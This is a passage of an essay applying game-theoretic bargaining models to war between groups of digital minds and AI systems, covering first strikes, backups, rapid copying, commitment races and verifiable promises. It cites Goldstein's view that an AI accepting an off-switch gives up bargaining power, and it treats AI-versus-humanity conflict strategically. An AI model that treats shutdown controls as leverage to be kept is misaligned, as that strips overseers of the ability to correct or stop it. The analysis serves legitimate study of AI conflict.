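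Fearon compares some states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone.

Suppose that whichever group strikes first wins with probability 0.8. Striking first is then worth 80 units minus the 10 lost in fighting, or 70. Each group therefore demands at least 70 units to hold back, and no split of 100 units satisfies both. Each would get 50 from an equal split and only 40 if both struck at once, but either could gain 20 by attacking while the other kept to the equal split.

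In general, if the first striker wins with probability *f* and fighting costs each side *c* units, each demands 100*f* − *c*. Both demands fit within 100 only if

*f* ≤ 0.5 + *c*/100.

| Cost of fighting to each side | Shares that both prefer to an even fight | Highest chance for the first striker at which a split holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 to 70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 40 to 60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 45 to 55 | 0.55 |
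| 2 | 48 to 52 | 0.52 |

When conquest leaves the hardware intact, both sides lose less by fighting, so fewer splits can keep the peace. If each side loses only 2 units in a fight, a 53 percent chance of winning for whoever strikes first is enough to make every split unstable.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders exaggerated that advantage in July 1914, but they had earlier been at peace with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage usually makes other disputes harder to settle by leaving less room for a deal. His argument is less reassuring for digital minds, because the advantage could appear suddenly when someone finds a security flaw and vanish when the flaw is repaired.

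### Backups and the power to hit back

Fearon points out that the threat of later punishment can't protect the gunslingers, because the victim of the first betrayal may not survive to retaliate. A digital mind with a backup beyond the attacker's reach can return and retaliate, so the threat can protect it.

Let *r* be the chance that a group restored from backup wins its machines back. A first striker who wins 80 percent of the time keeps its gains with probability 0.8 × (1 − *r*). If each side loses 10 units by fighting, a split holds when that probability is at most 0.6, so *r* must be at least 25 percent. Losses from the second fight would make peace easier still.

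However, backups also make war less frightening for the attacker, as in Shulman's example of a superorganism that can replace 90 percent of its members. If backups halved the losses from fighting to 5 units, *r* would have to be at least 31 percent.

A backup with no machine to run on makes war somewhat more likely, because it makes defeat less terrible without deterring an attack. Peace becomes more likely if the backup also comes with reserve machines and the means to use them. Ben's copies would have to convince Ann's that the reserve exists without revealing where it is, since Ann's copies would try to destroy it if they struck first.

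Backups might also help limit a war that has already started. Goldstein, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that enemies limit wars by recognising obvious lines, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

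Goldstein fears that people and AI systems would lack such lines, because AI systems may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return. Two groups of emulations would have more in common, so they could agree to pause prisoners rather than delete them, or to leave each other's backups alone. Both rules are easy to state, and each side would stand to lose the same thing if either rule broke down.

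### Fast copying and sudden shifts of power

A group that expects to become weaker may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. In Fearon's account, it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack later. The rival may promise not to use its new strength to demand better terms, but nobody can enforce that promise.

Powell works out how large the shift has to be. If war destroys a fraction *d* of what the sides are fighting over, and they care about the future almost as much as the present, the weakening side attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than

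*d*/(1 − *d*)

before they can bargain again. In the example, a fight destroys 20 of the 100 units, so *d* is 0.2 and the limit is 25 percentage points. If conquest destroyed only 4 units, the limit would be about 4 points.

Suppose each group's chance of winning equals its share of all the copies, and Ben's group starts with a third. If Ben's group doubles while Ann's stays the same size, its chance rises by 17 percentage points to a half. If it doubles twice before the next negotiation, its chance rises by 33 points to two thirds, and in that case Ann's copies would do better to attack immediately. If the losses from war were small, they would do better to attack even if Ben's group were going to double only once.

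Copies need machines, so Ann's side might notice Ben buying or renting them. A new skill could be harder to see coming, because once one copy learned it, the group could replace all the others with copies of that one. Goldstein expects AI systems to make similar jumps. Some of their abilities have appeared suddenly as developers used more data and computing power, and AI systems that help improve AI could speed this up.

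Speed needn't lead to war if the negotiators are fast too. Suppose Ben's chance of winning rises steadily from a third to two thirds over two weeks. If the groups renegotiate every day, his chance rises by only 2.4 percentage points between rounds, which is below the limit even when war would do little damage. If they renegotiate once a week, it rises by about 17 points. Frequent talks can keep up with steady growth, but not with a discovery that changes the odds in an hour.

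A rising group could also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, so that nobody had reason to attack them. Software makes this easier because Ben's group could share a new training method and still keep it, though a method that works only on Ben's brain wouldn't help Ann.

Computing time is a source of power because whoever has more of it can run more attackers. Fearon gives a similar example from 1939, when Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Powell shows that a concession causes war only if it changes the odds abruptly. In the version where war destroys part of the prize, the change must be at least the same *d*/(1 − *d*). Ben's copies could therefore safely give up a few hours of computing time,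 but giving up the password to the allocator might decide the next fight. Similarly, Goldstein argues that an AI system that accepts an off-switch has already given up much of its bargaining power.

### Decisions made in seconds

Fast thinking helps a digital mind most against attacks that take a long time to arrive. In an interview, *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg says that a missile fired at someone on Mars would take months to arrive, which leaves the target time to move. An emulation running at a hundred times human speed would have about four days to think during an hour's warning, but less than two minutes during a network attack that took one second.

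If one group runs much faster than another, it may be able to finish an attack before the other can respond, which makes striking first more tempting. The slower group might protect itself with an automatic response. Goldstein warns that faster decisions lead to more errors, and an automatic response to a false alarm could start a fight that neither group wanted. Delaying all messages from outside would be a safer protection for the slower group, though it would hinder trade somewhat.

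Clifton describes another danger, the "commitment race". In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but if both do so at once, they crash. Similarly, Ann's group could bind itself to fight unless it got 59 of the 100 units. Ben's group would then do best to accept 41, since a fight is worth only 40. If both groups did this at once, they would fight and get 40 each, although each could have had 50. When a group can bind itself quickly, its rival has less time to notice and give way.

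### Promises that others can check

Programs can sometimes make promises that people can't, because one program can read another. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to choose for it. One such program compares its own text with that of the other player's program and cooperates if the two match, but betrays otherwise.

In the earlier dilemma, Ann and her copy got 1 each for sparing each other and 0.6 each for fighting. If both hand in Tennenholtz's program, the texts match and each gets 1. If Ann hands in anything else, her copy's program attacks, so the most she can get is 0.6. She has no reason to cheat, even if she cares only about herself, she will never meet her copy again and no court can punish her.

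Tennenholtz proves something similar for games with any number of players. Suitable programs can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. The players can therefore keep a bargain, but the result doesn't determine which one they should choose. Ann's copies might still want 55 of the 100 units, and so might Ben's.

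Exact matching is also fragile, since one extra space in either text would lead both programs to betray. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that run the other player's program instead of comparing texts. Such programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, so differences in wording alone don't matter.

An emulation is far harder to read than a few lines of code. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that AI systems could let their rivals inspect copies of them, or build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Inspection would be risky for an emulation, because it could expose weaknesses that all its copies share. Ben's group would do better to put its machines under the control of a small program that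 both sides could read and that would block any order to attack. Ann's group would still need to know that the program was running and that Ben's group had no secret machines elsewhere, which the joint inspection teams described earlier could check.

Checkable promises could also save computing time that digital minds would otherwise use for defence. Powell shows that a state may prefer war if it would otherwise have to pay for deterrence indefinitely, and President Eisenhower seems to have considered attacking the Soviet Union in 1953 partly for this reason. Suppose the 100 units are a daily supply that two groups share equally, and a war would permanently destroy 20 of them. With an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each group would expect an average of 40 units a day from war, and the winner would no longer need defences. Either group would therefore prefer war if its defences used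 more than 10 of its 50 units a day. If the war destroyed only 4 units, this threshold would fall to 2. Both groups would gain by disarming together, if each could check that the other had done so.

The same methods can make threats more believable. In a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton warns that credible commitments could make conflict worse by letting several parties lock in demands that can't all be met. Clifton adds that openness helps a rival discover a dangerous commitment early, but also makes such commitments more useful, since a commitment has little effect on a rival who can't see it. Human law offers a partial remedy. It enforces many promises, but Clifton notes that it doesn't usually let people arrange to be jailed if they fail to carry out a threat. A program that enforced treaties between digital minds could likewise enforce promises not to attack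 and refuse to enforce threats.

### Minds that count costs differently

All of this assumes that both sides want to avoid the losses that fighting would bring. Clifton and his co-authors point out that a conflict that seems like a loss to us might not be one to the AI systems involved. Sandberg imagines a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering and wants to take resources from a neighbour that causes it.

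The bargaining model can allow for such aims up to a point. Suppose Ann's group dislikes Ben's so much that it values the destruction from a fight at 15 units, after subtracting its own losses. At even odds it demands 50 + 15 = 65 units, while Ben's group still demands 40, so no split satisfies both. If Ben's group would lose 20 units by fighting instead of 10, it would settle for 30, and a bargain would be possible again. In general, a bargain is possible whenever one side's losses from fighting are greater than the other's net enjoyment of it. The two sides might also bargain over the cause of the dislike. For example, Sandberg's civilisation might leave its neighbour alone if the neighbour stopped causing suffering.

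A superorganism whose members don't fear deletion still loses something by fighting, because it needs machines to pursue its aims. Emulations who fear death as humans do fit Fearon's model better, but their leaders may not. Powell shows that a ruling faction may prefer war to a good bargain if victory would help it stay in power. A leader who has a safe backup and sends other people's copies to fight has even less reason to consider all the losses.

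Clifton also doubts that AI systems will always behave like the rational agents in the model. Some may follow a messy set of learned rules, and others may have people involved in their decisions. Such systems could miss a bargain that would benefit everyone or, out of habit, not attack when the model predicts they would.

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. He thinks models of strategy are no use for understanding people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less in a fight as the gap in power grows. If Ann's group had a 99 percent chance of winning and would lose almost nothing in the fight, it would offer Ben's group little more than one unit in a hundred. Ben's group might accept that rather than fight, but it wouldn't be enough to keep many of its members running.
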